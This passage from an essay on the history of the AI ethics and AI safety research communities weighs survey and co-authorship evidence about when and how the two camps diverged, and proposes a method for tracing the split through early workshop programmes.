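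People from different disciplines did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the four risks were. In this group at least, people's training better predicted which methods they trusted than what worried them. This fits Dean and colleagues' account, in which the two fields differ mainly in how researchers learn to set up a problem. However, people who attend a conference on safe *and* ethical AI are probably among the least hostile members of either camp.

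Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines. The interviews suggest that money and prestige are among the reasons. One participant said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had planned a $300,000 study of how people work with AI but lost the grant for it. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Such pressures can keep fields apart even without a dispute about superintelligence.

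Because it groups people into these four areas, the survey is evidence about a difference between disciplines, which only partly overlaps with the ethics–safety split. An engineer who corrects biased hiring software and one who works on preventing extinction would both count as technical.

### What the figures can date

Roytburg and Miller combined the papers of 2020–2025 into one network, so their homophily figure doesn't show whether the camps drew apart or together during those years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection includes some older work, such as a 2015 paper on corrigibility, but their ethics papers begin in 2018, so there are no earlier ones to compare it with. Bo and colleagues' 93 participants averaged 4.4 years' experience. Only ten had nine years or more, so hardly any could have described the workshop years from memory.

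A high homophily figure in the 2020s is compatible with very different histories. Homophily might have been 95 percent in 2015 and fallen as the camps moved closer, it might have been 60 percent and risen as people who once worked together drifted apart, or it might have been 83 percent all along.

Many of the people in these later counts are also newcomers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers at the conferences it covered rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. So most of the safety papers from these six years appeared after the public quarrels of 2023, and their authors may have learned about the split from those quarrels.

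Other counts include the workshop years, but each covers only safety or only ethics. *AI safety* (2020), by Juric, Sandic and Brcic, found a significant increase in safety research from 2015, and an earlier review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found steady growth from 2016. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) searched titles and abstracts published up to 2017 for words related to ethics, and found ethical issues largely absent from the main tracks of the leading conferences, including NIPS and ICML. This fits the history of FAT/ML, whose founders took their subject to a workshop. These counts suggest that both subjects were still marginal, but they do not show whether the same people worked on both.

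Extending Roytburg and Miller's method back to 2014 would miss much of the work that defined each community in those years. They left out preprints and included workshop papers only if they appeared in official proceedings. These rules would exclude FAT/ML's papers, which were non-archival, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was a preprint.

A better method would compare the speakers and authors named in FAT/ML's programmes with the guests on FLI's lists for Puerto Rico and Asilomar, since these groups were not defined by keywords. A researcher could trace who wrote with whom, and who cited whom, before and after 2018. The surviving programmes are incomplete and the groups would be small, but the researcher could at least look for the start of the split in the years when it might have happened.
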